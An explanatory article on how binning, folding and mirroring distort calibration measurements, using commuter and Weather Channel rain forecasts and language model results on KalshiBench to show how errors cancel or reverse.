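# How binning and symmetrisation distort the measured calibration of language model confidence

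## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days given a 70% chance, on 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on for every value the forecaster uses. Meteorologists have checked their forecasts this way for decades, and medical statisticians do the same for estimates of disease risk. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models, which can state a probability when asked.

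One outcome can hardly refute a forecast of 70%, so checking calibration requires many forecasts. Few forecasts share exactly the same value, so evaluators sort them into bins, which are ranges of stated probability, and average everything within each bin. Many also symmetrise, which means they treat a 20% chance of rain as an 80% chance of dry weather, so that forecasts below 50% are grouped with those above it. Either step can hide an error, reverse its apparent direction or make one appear where there is none.

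Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, which the evaluator codes as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The calibration curve c(p) is the frequency of the event among all forecasts of p:

c(p) = Pr(y = 1 given a stated probability of p)

Perfect calibration means that c(p) = p throughout. The evaluator decides which outcome gets the 1, and this choice is the event coding.

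Testing a language model's calibration also requires choosing which measure of confidence to use. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish between the confidence a model states in words, the probabilities it assigns internally to each token (a word or piece of a word), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly in another, and users see only the text. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

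### The probability of an event and confidence in an answer

A model's stated probability can refer to an event or to the model's own answer. If a user asks whether a central bank will cut rates in March, the model can give the probability of a cut, which is an event probability. If the user asks for the capital of Australia, the model can reply "Canberra" and give the probability that this reply is right, which is an answer confidence. Machine learning mostly works with answer confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a standard reference for the measures below, defines confidence as the probability that a network's own prediction is correct, so about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. In that paper y = 1 means that the prediction was correct, whereas in weather forecasting it means that it rained.

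An event probability for a yes-or-no question can be converted into an answer confidence, but the conversion loses information. A model that puts 30% on yes should answer no with 70% confidence. Anyone who sees only the 70% cannot tell whether the model leaned towards yes or no.

In some evaluations, the prompt requests one quantity and the scoring uses the other. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The prompt requested a yes-or-no answer and the model's confidence that the answer is "yes", which is an event probability. It then added that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes answer confidence. The models seem to have interpreted these conflicting instructions differently. Claude Opus 4.5 put 177 of its 300 numbers in the bins below 50%, which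 is natural for event probabilities when only 40% of the questions resolved yes. GPT-5.2-XHigh put only one there. If its numbers had been probabilities of yes and its answers had matched them, it would have answered yes almost every time and been right about 40% of the time. Its accuracy was 65.3%, so it must have answered no to many questions and given high numbers for those answers.

In Nel's reliability data, however, the column labelled accuracy averages 40% for both models, which is how often the answer was yes. The calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, the worst of the five, therefore largely measures the gap between the model's confidence in being right and the frequency of yes. Its mean confidence of 80.1% was about 15 points above its actual accuracy, which is still a substantial error but a much smaller one.

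Separate fields help. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requests the probability that a question resolves as true and then, on its own line, the model's confidence in that probability. (This last number is neither of the two above: a model can be very sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.)

### A reliability diagram from twenty forecasts

Suppose that on each of twenty mornings a commuter states the probability that the 8:10 train will be late. The train is late on eight of those mornings, a base rate of 40%. We group the stated probabilities into five bins of equal width.

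| Bin | Forecasts on late mornings (%) | Forecasts on punctual mornings (%) | Mean forecast | Observed frequency | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10 | 5, 10, 10, 15 | 10% | 1 of 5 = 20% | −10 |
| 20–40% | 30 | 25, 30, 35 | 30% | 1 of 4 = 25% | +5 |
| 40–60% | 50 | 50 | 50% | 1 of 2 = 50% | 0 |
| 60–80% | 65, 70 | 70, 75 | 70% | 2 of 4 = 50% | +20 |
| 80–100% | 90, 90, 95 | 85, 90 | 90% | 3 of 5 = 60% | +30 |

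The reliability diagram has five points, one for each bin, with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show that forecasts were too high, and points above it show that they were too low. Guo and colleagues warn that the plot alone does not show how many forecasts each point represents. Many diagrams therefore include the counts, as values beside the points or as a histogram, according to *Forecast verification*, a reference site maintained by meteorologists. The counts matter here because the bins hold only two to five forecasts each, so chance alone can produce large gaps.

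The two conventions are equal-width bins and equal-count bins. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), a paper on image and text classifiers, used equal-count bins of about 100 predictions each because confidence values are not spread evenly over the scale. Regrouping the same forecasts and outcomes from the commuter example into five bins of four changes the largest gap to 50 points, at a mean forecast of 75%.

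### Four numbers that summarise the result

Let N be the total number of forecasts. For each bin k, let nₖ be the number of forecasts in the bin, fₖ their mean and oₖ the observed frequency.

The signed gap is the mean forecast minus the base rate. It needs no bins.

signed gap = 50% − 40% = +10 points

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its count.

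ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − oₖ| = (5×10 + 4×5 + 2×0 + 4×20 + 5×30) / 20 = 15 points

The ECE exceeds the signed gap because the error of −10 in the lowest bin no longer offsets the positive errors in other bins. But errors still offset each other within each bin, so with one bin for the whole scale the ECE would fall to 10 points, the size of the signed gap.

The RMS (root mean square) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end.

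RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − oₖ)² ) = √335 ≈ 18.3 points

On the same bins it can never be smaller than the ECE, and it punishes a few large gaps more than many small ones.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, compares each forecast directly with its outcome.

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² = 4.94 / 20 = 0.247

A perfect Brier score is zero, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who believes that an event has probability q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) point out in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* that absolute error lacks this property. Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% probability does best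 by saying 100%. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, and statisticians can split it into those parts.

It can also expose a confusion between the probability of an event and confidence in an answer. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) collected one confidence number per forecasting question, used it as the probability of yes in the Brier score, and described it as confidence in being correct for the ECE. One of their printed examples is a "no" with a confidence of 0.34, and another is a "no" with a "high confidence" of 0.85. On 25 geopolitics questions, they report that GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time with a Brier score of 0.40. Those two figures cannot both be correct if the confidence numbers are probabilities of yes that agree with the model's answers, because each right answer would then score at most 0.25 and each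 wrong one at most 1, giving an average of at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

### Overprediction and overconfidence

A forecaster can go wrong by expecting the event too readily. This is overprediction, and it pushes the whole calibration curve below the diagonal:

| Stated probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
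| Gap in points | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

A forecaster can also stray too far from 50% in both directions. This is overconfidence, and it makes the curve too flat, so that it crosses the diagonal in the middle:

| Stated probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Gap in points | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |

With equal numbers of forecasts at each value, the overpredictor has a signed gap of +10 points and an ECE of 10, while the overconfident forecaster has a signed gap of zero and an ECE of 12. The ECE alone barely distinguishes them. The upper half of the curve doesn't distinguish them either, because both forecasters state probabilities that are too high there. They differ below 50%, but folding merges that half into the other by replacing each p below 50% with 1 − p for the opposite outcome. If the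 evaluator counts punctual trains instead of late ones, overprediction becomes underprediction, but overconfidence remains overconfidence. The commuter above shows some of each error, with a signed gap of +10 points and forecasts that are too low at the bottom of the scale and far too high at the top.

Both errors can be measured at once. Lai and colleagues trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 proposed fitting a straight line on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of p is log(p/(1 − p)) and equals zero at 50%:

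log-odds of c(p) = a + b × log-odds of p

Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. An intercept a below 0 indicates overprediction, and a slope b below 1 indicates overconfidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used this model on 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. At first, their slopes were about 0.28 and they slightly underpredicted cancer. With an intercept of zero, a slope of 0.28 means that cells rated 90% likely to be cancerous are cancerous about 65% of the time. One group then practised alongside a classifier that displayed cautious probabilities, and its average slope rose to 0.55, which would raise that 65% to 77%. The slope barely changed in the other two groups, but the underprediction largely disappeared in all three, which shows that the two errors can change separately.

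They can also occur together. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on 4,888 Austrian patients. Its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme.

Usage differs between fields in two confusing ways. First, meteorologists often measure overconfidence from the base rate instead of from 50%. In *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts*, where each category has a base rate of one third, Wilks describes overconfident forecasts as too high above one third and too low below it. By that standard, a forecast of 40% for an event that happens 37% of the time is overconfident, even though 40% is closer to 50% than 37% is. The two definitions coincide when the base rate is 50%, as it was for the blood cells. Second, *Forecast verification* labels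 points below the diagonal overforecasting, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense label them overconfidence. Each label is correct for the way its source codes the event. When y = 1 means "my answer is correct", giving the event too high a probability is overconfidence in the everyday sense.

### Calibration as a test of honesty

Honesty evaluations use calibration because a stated probability is a claim about how much the speaker knows. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) define epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification for them, so a model that is often right can still fail. Their 3,000 questions cover invented entities, events after the end of training, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. They score how often a model holds back, how often it avoids outright falsehoods, and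 how well its confidence tracks correctness when it does answer. Across 14 models, the calibration score did not reliably correlate with the scores for restraint, although such a small sample leaves much uncertainty. *Position* (2026) treats calibration as self-description, since a model that states its chance of answering a question correctly is predicting its own behaviour, and researchers can check the prediction by asking the question repeatedly.

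Good calibration is limited evidence of honesty. The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's consistency, its match with the forecaster's best judgement, from its quality, its match with what happened, which includes calibration. Lai and colleagues cite a 1983 observation by Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg that well-calibrated forecasts need not be the forecaster's honest beliefs. For example, a commuter who hears of a signal failure but still states the usual 40% stays calibrated in the long run while concealing the news. Testing consistency directly would require a measure of the model's intrinsic confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) attempts such a test by comparing that confidence with how decisive the model's wording sounds, without using the true answer.

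The commuter who always says 40% also shows how a calibrated forecaster can be useless. Over the twenty mornings, this constant forecast has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.240, slightly better than the real forecasts' 0.247, but it doesn't distinguish late mornings from punctual ones. A common measure of how well forecasts do this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen late morning received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen punctual one, with ties counting half. The constant forecast scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and the real forecasts score 0.69.

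Language models can end up close to the constant forecast. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) rescaled the confidence of the model Jais with a single adjustable parameter. The ECE became small because nearly every question had a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy, but the AUROC stayed between 0.579 and 0.600. Training can have a similar effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a Brier penalty on its answer confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

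## Rain forecasts that ran too high, and what folding does to them

The Weather Channel, an American television network and website, gives the chance of rain in steps of ten percentage points. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared these forecasts with weather station observations. When the company forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Most of the error therefore lay below 50%, in the half of the scale that folding merges into the upper half.

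### Forecasts and rain gauges, 2004 to 2006

Bickel and Kim copied the forecasts from the website once a day between 2 November 2004 and 16 January 2006. They began with one city in each of the fifty states and dropped eight whose nearest station was too far away, which left 42. Each forecast covered the hours from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and a day counted as wet if the station measured at least 0.01 inch of rain or snow. They had 169,163 forecasts across ten lead times, from the same day to nine days ahead.

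The 17,338 same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, and it rained in 18.0% of cases, a signed gap of +5.2 points.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Range expected if calibrated | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,316 | 0% | outside the range |
| 10% | 2,469 | 8.4–11.6% | outside the range |
| 20% | 4,930 | 18.5–21.5% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 2,065 | 27.4–32.6% | outside the range |
| 40% | 799 | 35.5–44.5% | inside |
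| 50% | 909 | 45.7–54.3% | inside |
| 60% | 602 | 54.9–65.1% | inside |
| 70% | 234 | 62.3–77.7% | inside |
| 80% | 606 | 75.8–84.2% | inside |
| 90% | 175 | 84.2–95.8% | inside |
| 100% | 233 | 100% | outside the range |

The third column gives a consistency band, the range in which the observed frequency would fall 99% of the time if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. For N forecasts of f, it extends 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N) on either side of f. The formula assumes independent forecasts, but neighbouring days are not independent, so the true bands are somewhat wider. The extra width hardly matters at 20%, where the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is about ten times the half-width of the band. At 0% the band has no width, so a single wet day puts the observed frequency outside it.

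The company forecast a 20% chance of rain more often than any other value. Those 4,930 forecasts implied 986 wet days (counting each city separately), but there were only 271. All the same-day forecasts together implied 4,027 wet days, compared with an actual 3,121, so the 20% forecasts account for about four fifths of the net excess. They were still informative, because those days were much drier than average, but viewers had no way of knowing that a 20% forecast meant rain only 5.5% of the time.

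Same-day forecasts overpredicted rain by 8.6 points from April to September and by 2.9 points in the cooler months. The overprediction shrank at first as lead time increased, but long-range forecasts were much too far from the base rate. Nine days ahead, the company gave a 60% chance of rain 2,306 times and a 0% chance 3,154 times, yet it rained between 12% and 32% of the time at every stated probability. Bickel and Kim note that calibration need not worsen with lead time, because a forecaster who knows less can stay closer to the base rate.

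Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise with nearly 13 million forecasts from three providers, covering 734 stations from 2008 to 2010. By then The Weather Channel's average forecast was about one point too low, although its one-day forecasts in the cooler months were still 3.2 points too high. The error in low forecasts persisted in some places. *What's the chance of rain?*, a set of conversion tables from the same data, shows that in California and Nevada it rained after only 7% of one-day forecasts of 20% in the warm season. But in the Southeast, according to *TWC Southeast*, it rained after 17% of the 20% forecasts in the cooler months, with all lead times combined.

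### Why forecasters lean towards rain

Forecasters call this lean towards rain the wet bias, and the usual explanation is commercial. Sharp (2012), in *tut tut tut looks like rain*, quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who argued that people forgive a forecast of rain on a day that turns out fine but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". Silver writes in his book, in a passage reproduced by Econlib, that the company exaggerated the chance of rain deliberately and was willing to admit it.

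Bickel and Kim, also drawing on conversations with Rose, offer a more mechanical explanation. The company's meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probabilities directly. A program then searched for the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry weather, and the program seems to have treated all such values as nearly equivalent. This could explain why the company stated 10% much less often than 0% or 20% in its same-day forecasts.

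The two explanations could both be true. A company that wanted to protect its viewers from surprises would gain most by raising its low forecasts, because people leave their umbrellas at home when the forecast chance of rain is low. It would then have little reason to fix a tool that already raised those forecasts. The verification data cannot show how much of the bias was deliberate.

If ratings were the only reason forecasters overstated the chance of rain, public forecasters should not do it. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) describes an analysis by Eric Floehr in which commercial forecasts regularly overstated the chance of rain, while those of the National Weather Service, the government's forecaster, matched the outcomes better. Floehr's later study with Bickel and Kim, however, found that the Service's average forecasts were 1.7 to 6.0 points too low. Part of that gap may come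 from the study treating blanks as 0%, because the Service did not display 0% and seldom displayed 10%.

Government forecasters have overestimated the chance of rain too. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, review a 1951 test of 1,095 forecasts by eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City. The forecast probabilities were too high over most of the scale. They suggest that this was natural hedging, since the public is less likely to complain about carrying an umbrella for nothing than about getting wet. But by 1967–68, the Bureau's forecasts for the nearest period had a mean absolute error of only 3 points, so the bias is not inevitable.

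The definition of rain also affects the result. Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe a study of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, in which it was unclear whether the forecasters meant to include traces of less than 0.01 inch. Their six-hour forecasts were too high if traces did not count as rain, and their twelve-hour forecasts were too low if traces did. Bickel and Kim treated traces as dry, so counting them as rain would have narrowed the gap at 20% somewhat.

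### Folding the rain forecasts

The counts in the table make it possible to fold The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of 20% and 80%. Of the 4,930 days with a 20% chance of rain, 4,659 stayed dry. Folding turns them into 4,930 forecasts of an 80% chance of dry weather, which were right 94.5% of the time. It then adds the 606 forecasts of an 80% chance of rain. If exactly 80% of those came true, that makes another 485 correct forecasts:

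(4,659 + 485) / (4,930 + 606) = 5,144 / 5,536 ≈ 93%

The consistency band allows a frequency anywhere from 76% to 84% for the rain forecasts. Across that range, the folded group's overall frequency stays between 92% and 94%, because nine tenths of its forecasts come from the dry side.

A folded reliability diagram would therefore show a forecaster who says 80% and is right 93% of the time. Only the low forecasts needed correcting, towards dry weather, but the diagram suggests that the forecaster is underconfident and that every forecast should move away from 50%. A viewer who read an 80% chance of rain as 93% would be worse off, because that forecast was already about right. If forecasters deliberately stated a higher chance of rain than they believed, the folded diagram also no longer shows which outcome they favoured.

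Different forecasts can produce almost the same folded result. In the warm-season tables for California and Nevada, rain occurred after 7% of the one-day forecasts of 20% and 95% of the one-day forecasts of 80%, though the second figure may rest on as few as 30 forecasts. After folding, the two groups were right 93% and 95% of the time, so any mixture of them falls in between. These forecasts really were too cautious at both 20% and 80%. The folded point is nearly the same as for 2004 to 2006, although forecasts of an 80% chance of rain were about right in the earlier data and 15 points too low in the later data.

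### How the errors combine

Let n(p) be the number of forecasts at p, and let e(p) = c(p) − p be the observed frequency minus the stated probability. Overprediction makes e negative. (The signed gap has the opposite sign.)

Take a value q above 50% and its complement 1 − q. An event with a stated probability of 1 − q happens with frequency c(1 − q), so the opposite outcome happens with frequency 1 − c(1 − q). Folding assigns that outcome a probability of q. The error of the folded forecast is

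1 − c(1 − q) − q = (1 − q) − c(1 − q) = −e(1 − q)

The error has the same size as before but the opposite sign. Averaging it with the error of the forecasts that were already at q gives

folded error at q = [n(q)e(q) − n(1 − q)e(1 − q)] / [n(q) + n(1 − q)]

Folding reverses the sign of the error at 1 − q before combining it with the error at q. An overpredictor's errors are negative at both values, so they offset each other after the reversal. An overconfident forecaster's error is negative at q and positive at 1 − q, so after the reversal both are negative and cannot cancel.

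Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 30% chance, of which 20 happen, and another 100 events a 70% chance, of which 60 happen. Both sets of forecasts are 10 points too high, so the ECE is 10 points. Folding turns the 30% forecasts into 70% forecasts of the opposite outcome, and 80 of those are right. Together with the other 60, that makes 140 of 200, or 70%, so the folded ECE is zero.

Equal counts were needed for that perfect score. The table keeps the same forecaster and changes only how often each value occurs.

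| Forecasts of 30% | Forecasts of 70% | ECE before folding | Right at a stated 70% after folding | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 20 happen | 100, of which 60 happen | 10 points | 140 of 200 = 70% | perfect calibration |
| 300, of which 60 happen | 100, of which 60 happen | 10 points | 300 of 400 = 75% | underconfidence |
| 100, of which 20 happen | 300, of which 180 happen | 10 points | 260 of 400 = 65% | overconfidence |

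The forecaster overstates the chance of rain by 10 points in every row. After folding, it looks underconfident where rain is rare, because many of its forecasts are low, and overconfident where rain is common, because many are high. Two folded results can therefore differ only because the mix of questions differs.

To separate the two kinds of error, let S be the average of e(q) and e(1 − q), and let T be half of e(q) − e(1 − q). A negative S is overprediction and a negative T is overconfidence. Substituting e(q) = S + T and e(1 − q) = S − T into the formula gives

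folded error at q = T + S × [n(q) − n(1 − q)] / [n(q) + n(1 − q)]

Folding therefore leaves T unchanged but multiplies S by the imbalance between the two counts. For The Weather Channel's forecasts of 20% and 80%, e(80%) is about zero and e(20%) is −14.5 points, so S is about −7.3 and T about +7.3. The imbalance is (606 − 4,930)/5,536 = −0.78, which makes the folded error 7.3 + 5.7, or about 13 points. The 5.7 points, less than half of the apparent underconfidence, come from overprediction of rain. The other 7.3 are genuine underconfidence in the sense that the low forecasts were too close to 50%.

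Overconfidence remains visible after folding even without such a balance of counts. Among the forecasts for nine days ahead, the company gave a 0% chance of rain 3,154 times and never gave a 100% chance. Folding turns the zeros into forecasts of dry weather with 100% confidence, of which at most 88% were right, so the overconfidence still shows. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 study by Root in which 4,138 rain forecasts were too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top. Folding would preserve that overconfidence too.

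Because errors can cancel, folding can lower the ECE but cannot raise it. Before folding, the pair q and 1 − q contributes n(q)|e(q)| + n(1 − q)|e(1 − q)|, divided by the total number of forecasts. Afterwards it contributes |n(q)e(q) − n(1 − q)e(1 − q)|, divided by the same total. By the triangle inequality, the second contribution is never larger than the first. The RMS calibration error cannot rise either.

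The argument also applies to bins, provided each bin above 50% has a mirror image below it and no bin straddles 50%. Ten equal-width bins meet this condition, but five do not, because the middle one runs from 40% to 60%. Suppose 35 of 100 events forecast at 45% happen, and 65 of 100 events forecast at 55% happen. The middle bin then has a mean forecast of 50% and an observed frequency of 50%, so its gap is zero. After folding, all 200 forecasts are 55% and 130 of them, or 65%, are right, so the gap is 10 points.

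Folding the forecasts can lower the ECE, but it does not change the Brier score, because (p − y)² is the same whether the forecast is p for the event or 1 − p for its opposite.

### Mirroring

Mirroring keeps each forecast p with its outcome y and adds a second forecast, 1 − p, with outcome 1 − y. Each pair of forecasts averages 50%, and so does each pair of outcomes, so the signed gap between the mean forecast and the mean outcome is always zero. A forecaster in a desert who gives a 90% chance of rain every day would have no signed gap after mirroring.

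The upper half of a mirrored diagram matches the folded one, and the lower half is the same curve rotated about the centre. With mirrored bins, the ECE is the same as after folding. Cox's log-odds line always has an intercept of zero on mirrored data, so it can't show overprediction, though its slope can still show overconfidence. In a mirrored diagram with ten points, five repeat the other five, so it provides no more evidence than the folded diagram with five.

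Mirroring makes forecasts of exactly 50% look perfectly calibrated. It counts each forecast twice, once for the event and once for its opposite, so one of the two always comes true. The Weather Channel made 909 same-day forecasts of 50%, and mirroring would have made them look perfectly calibrated even if it had rained every time. Pooling all the options of a multiple-choice question similarly fixes the average at 25% when there are four options.

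### Two-choice quizzes

Much of psychology's evidence on overconfidence is collected in folded form, so folding is less strange than these examples suggest. Lichtenstein and colleagues give as an example the question of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In what they call the half-range method, people choose the answer they think more likely and state the probability that it is correct, which must be at least 50%. In the full-range method, the experimenter picks one of the two answers and people state its probability, from 0% to 100%.

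Half-range answers are answer confidences. Lichtenstein and colleagues review an experiment in which forty members of the armed forces answered fifty half-range questions, including whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and were substantially overconfident. *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020), which examines when such results show that people are irrational, gives a typical pattern from the later literature, in which people are right about 60% of the time on answers they hold with 80% confidence. Measuring this overconfidence doesn't require knowing how often people favoured the answer printed first.

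Full-range experiments can test whether folding would lose anything. Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave 131 people 100 two-choice questions, asking half of them for the probability of the first answer and the other half for that of the second. The combined curve was roughly symmetric, with the error at 20% about equal and opposite to the error at 80%, so S was close to zero. Most of the weather curves in the same review were not symmetric. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in the consequences of errors, since forecasters may prefer one kind of mistake to the other, while people taking a quiz have no reason to.

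Varda Liberman and Amos Tversky formalised the distinction in *On the Evaluation of Probability Judgments* (1993), which Tversky had already summarised in *Decision Under Conflict* (1992). The designated form of a set of forecasts uses one coding of the outcomes, such as rain versus no rain. The inclusive form contains every event and its complement, which is what mirroring produces. Calibration measures from the two forms describe different characteristics of judgement, and the values of the designated measures depend on the coding. They also distinguish specific overconfidence, which is giving too much probability to a designated outcome such as rain, from generic overconfidence, which is giving too much to whichever outcome the forecaster thinks more likely.

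The algebra is consistent with this, since recoding the event reverses the sign of S and leaves T unchanged. Folding is a reasonable way to measure T when S is zero or the counts on the two sides are equal, but a poor way to find out whether S is zero.

### When folding is legitimate

Folding loses little when the labels are arbitrary. If "answer A" is just the answer the test's author typed first, a tendency to overrate answer A may be of no interest. Assigning the labels by coin toss before asking the questions is a stronger safeguard, because it prevents a steady preference, such as for liquids over minerals, from consistently favouring one label.

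Shuffling the labels before the forecaster answers does not remove every bias that folding could hide. Some people might give too high a probability to whatever statement they are asked about, so that those asked about "absinthe is a liqueur" overrate it, and those asked about "absinthe is a precious stone" overrate that. The full-range curve would then lie below the diagonal throughout, and folding would cancel the error again. Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's symmetric curve is evidence that their volunteers did not do this much. Evaluators cannot assume the same of language models, whose probabilities for a question and its negation do not always add up to 100%. Shuffling the labels after the forecaster has answered does not help, because it does the same averaging as mirroring, only at random.

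Where the conditions hold, folding makes miscalibration easier to detect. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when the right figure is 35% and 80% when it is 70%. On a test of 100 questions, the probability that this person would appear perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half. Folding puts both errors in the same bin, where they reinforce each other. If the counts are equal, it also doubles the number of forecasts behind each point, which cuts the standard error by about 30%. But Lichtenstein and colleagues approved of using both responses only when the questions are varied, as in a general knowledge test. They warned that with a repeated question like "Will it rain tomorrow?", using both would tend to obscure a constant bias.

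Amateur forecasters who score their own predictions defend folding on similar grounds. They often have only a few dozen predictions, so it helps to have more in each bin. They also argue that a 20% chance of an event is the same claim as an 80% chance of its opposite, so a point below the diagonal at 80% reflects the same mistake as a point above it at 20%.

The claims are equivalent, and recoding every forecast would be harmless. But folding recodes only the forecasts below 50%, which breaks up a pattern that runs across the whole scale. Some amateurs report that their own curves look fine above 50% but show overprediction below it, much like The Weather Channel's.

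One suggested remedy is to word every question so that the forecast is above 50%, adding "it is not the case that" where necessary. This folds the forecasts before they are made. It may do no harm with a miscellaneous list of news questions, but it would make general optimism hard to see in a list of the forecaster's own projects, where "yes" usually means finishing on time. If someone gives 30% to projects that finish on time 20% of the time, and 70% to equally many projects that do so 60% of the time, their folded record would be perfect even though they miss deadlines more often than they expect.

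## Language models answering yes-or-no forecasting questions

Prediction markets ask whether something will happen by a certain date, so a model can lean towards "yes". KalshiBench, the set of 300 Kalshi questions on which Nel tested five models, shows how hard that lean is to measure when the numbers mean different things for different models. Nel drew the questions at random from those that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models, and kept at most two from any series of similar questions. About three fifths were about sports, politics or entertainment, and 40% resolved yes.

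### What "confidence" means in KalshiBench

A model that followed the prompt and gave its confidence in "yes" should have put a number below 50% beside nearly every "no".

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Mean folded confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | +4.5 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | +12.3 points |
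| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | +16.0 points |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.433 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | +14.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | +9.4 points |

Only Claude came close. The other four often answered "no" with a number above 50%, which makes sense only as confidence in the "no". Claude has the fewest such contradictions and the lowest ECE, GPT-5.2-XHigh has the most and the highest ECE, and the other three fall between them on both counts. Much of the spread in ECE therefore reflects how each model read the prompt. (The published bins leave out three of Qwen3's numbers and one of DeepSeek's, which is too few to matter here.)

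Nel's paper treats the forecasts as probabilities of yes in its Brier scores, ECE and reliability data, but folds them before averaging in a separate table of average confidence. Claude's average in that table is 73.8%, which matches its binned forecasts after folding. The unfolded average is 44.2%.

Folding happens to resolve the ambiguity in the prompt. A model that is 90% sure of "no" may write 10%, meaning the probability of yes, or 90%, meaning its confidence in the answer, and both fold to 90%. The last column of the table compares folded confidence with the accuracy of the stated answers, so it is fair to all five models. All five were still overconfident, but by 4.5 to 16 points, and the largest gap was Qwen3's rather than GPT-5.2's.

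Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The folded figures support this more weakly, with gaps of 12 to 16 points for the three reasoning models and 4.5 and 9.4 points for the other two. Nel's conclusion that only Claude beat a constant forecast of the base rate depends heavily on the mix-up. The constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.24. GPT-5.2's reported score is 0.433, but its average confidence (80.1% overall and 76.9% when it was wrong) and the spread of its numbers across the bins imply a score of about 0.25 for its answer confidence, which is nearly level with the constant forecast.

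Folded numbers cannot show whether a model expected "yes" too readily. Unfolded numbers cannot show this either if the model misread the prompt. For example, GPT-5.2's numbers averaged about 80%, but it answered "yes" to only 69 of the 300 questions.

### Folding Claude's forecasts

Claude mostly stated the probability of yes, so its forecasts can show what folding hides. Each row in the table below combines a bin above 50% with its mirror image under 50%.

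| Stated probability of the likelier side | Right when that side was "no" | Right when that side was "yes" | Right after folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 24 of 36 = 67% | 12 of 34 = 35% | 36 of 70 = 51% |
| 60–70% | 20 of 31 = 65% | 21 of 29 = 72% | 41 of 60 = 68% |
| 70–80% | 28 of 42 = 67% | 13 of 24 = 54% | 41 of 66 = 62% |
| 80–90% | 26 of 32 = 81% | 11 of 16 = 69% | 37 of 48 = 77% |
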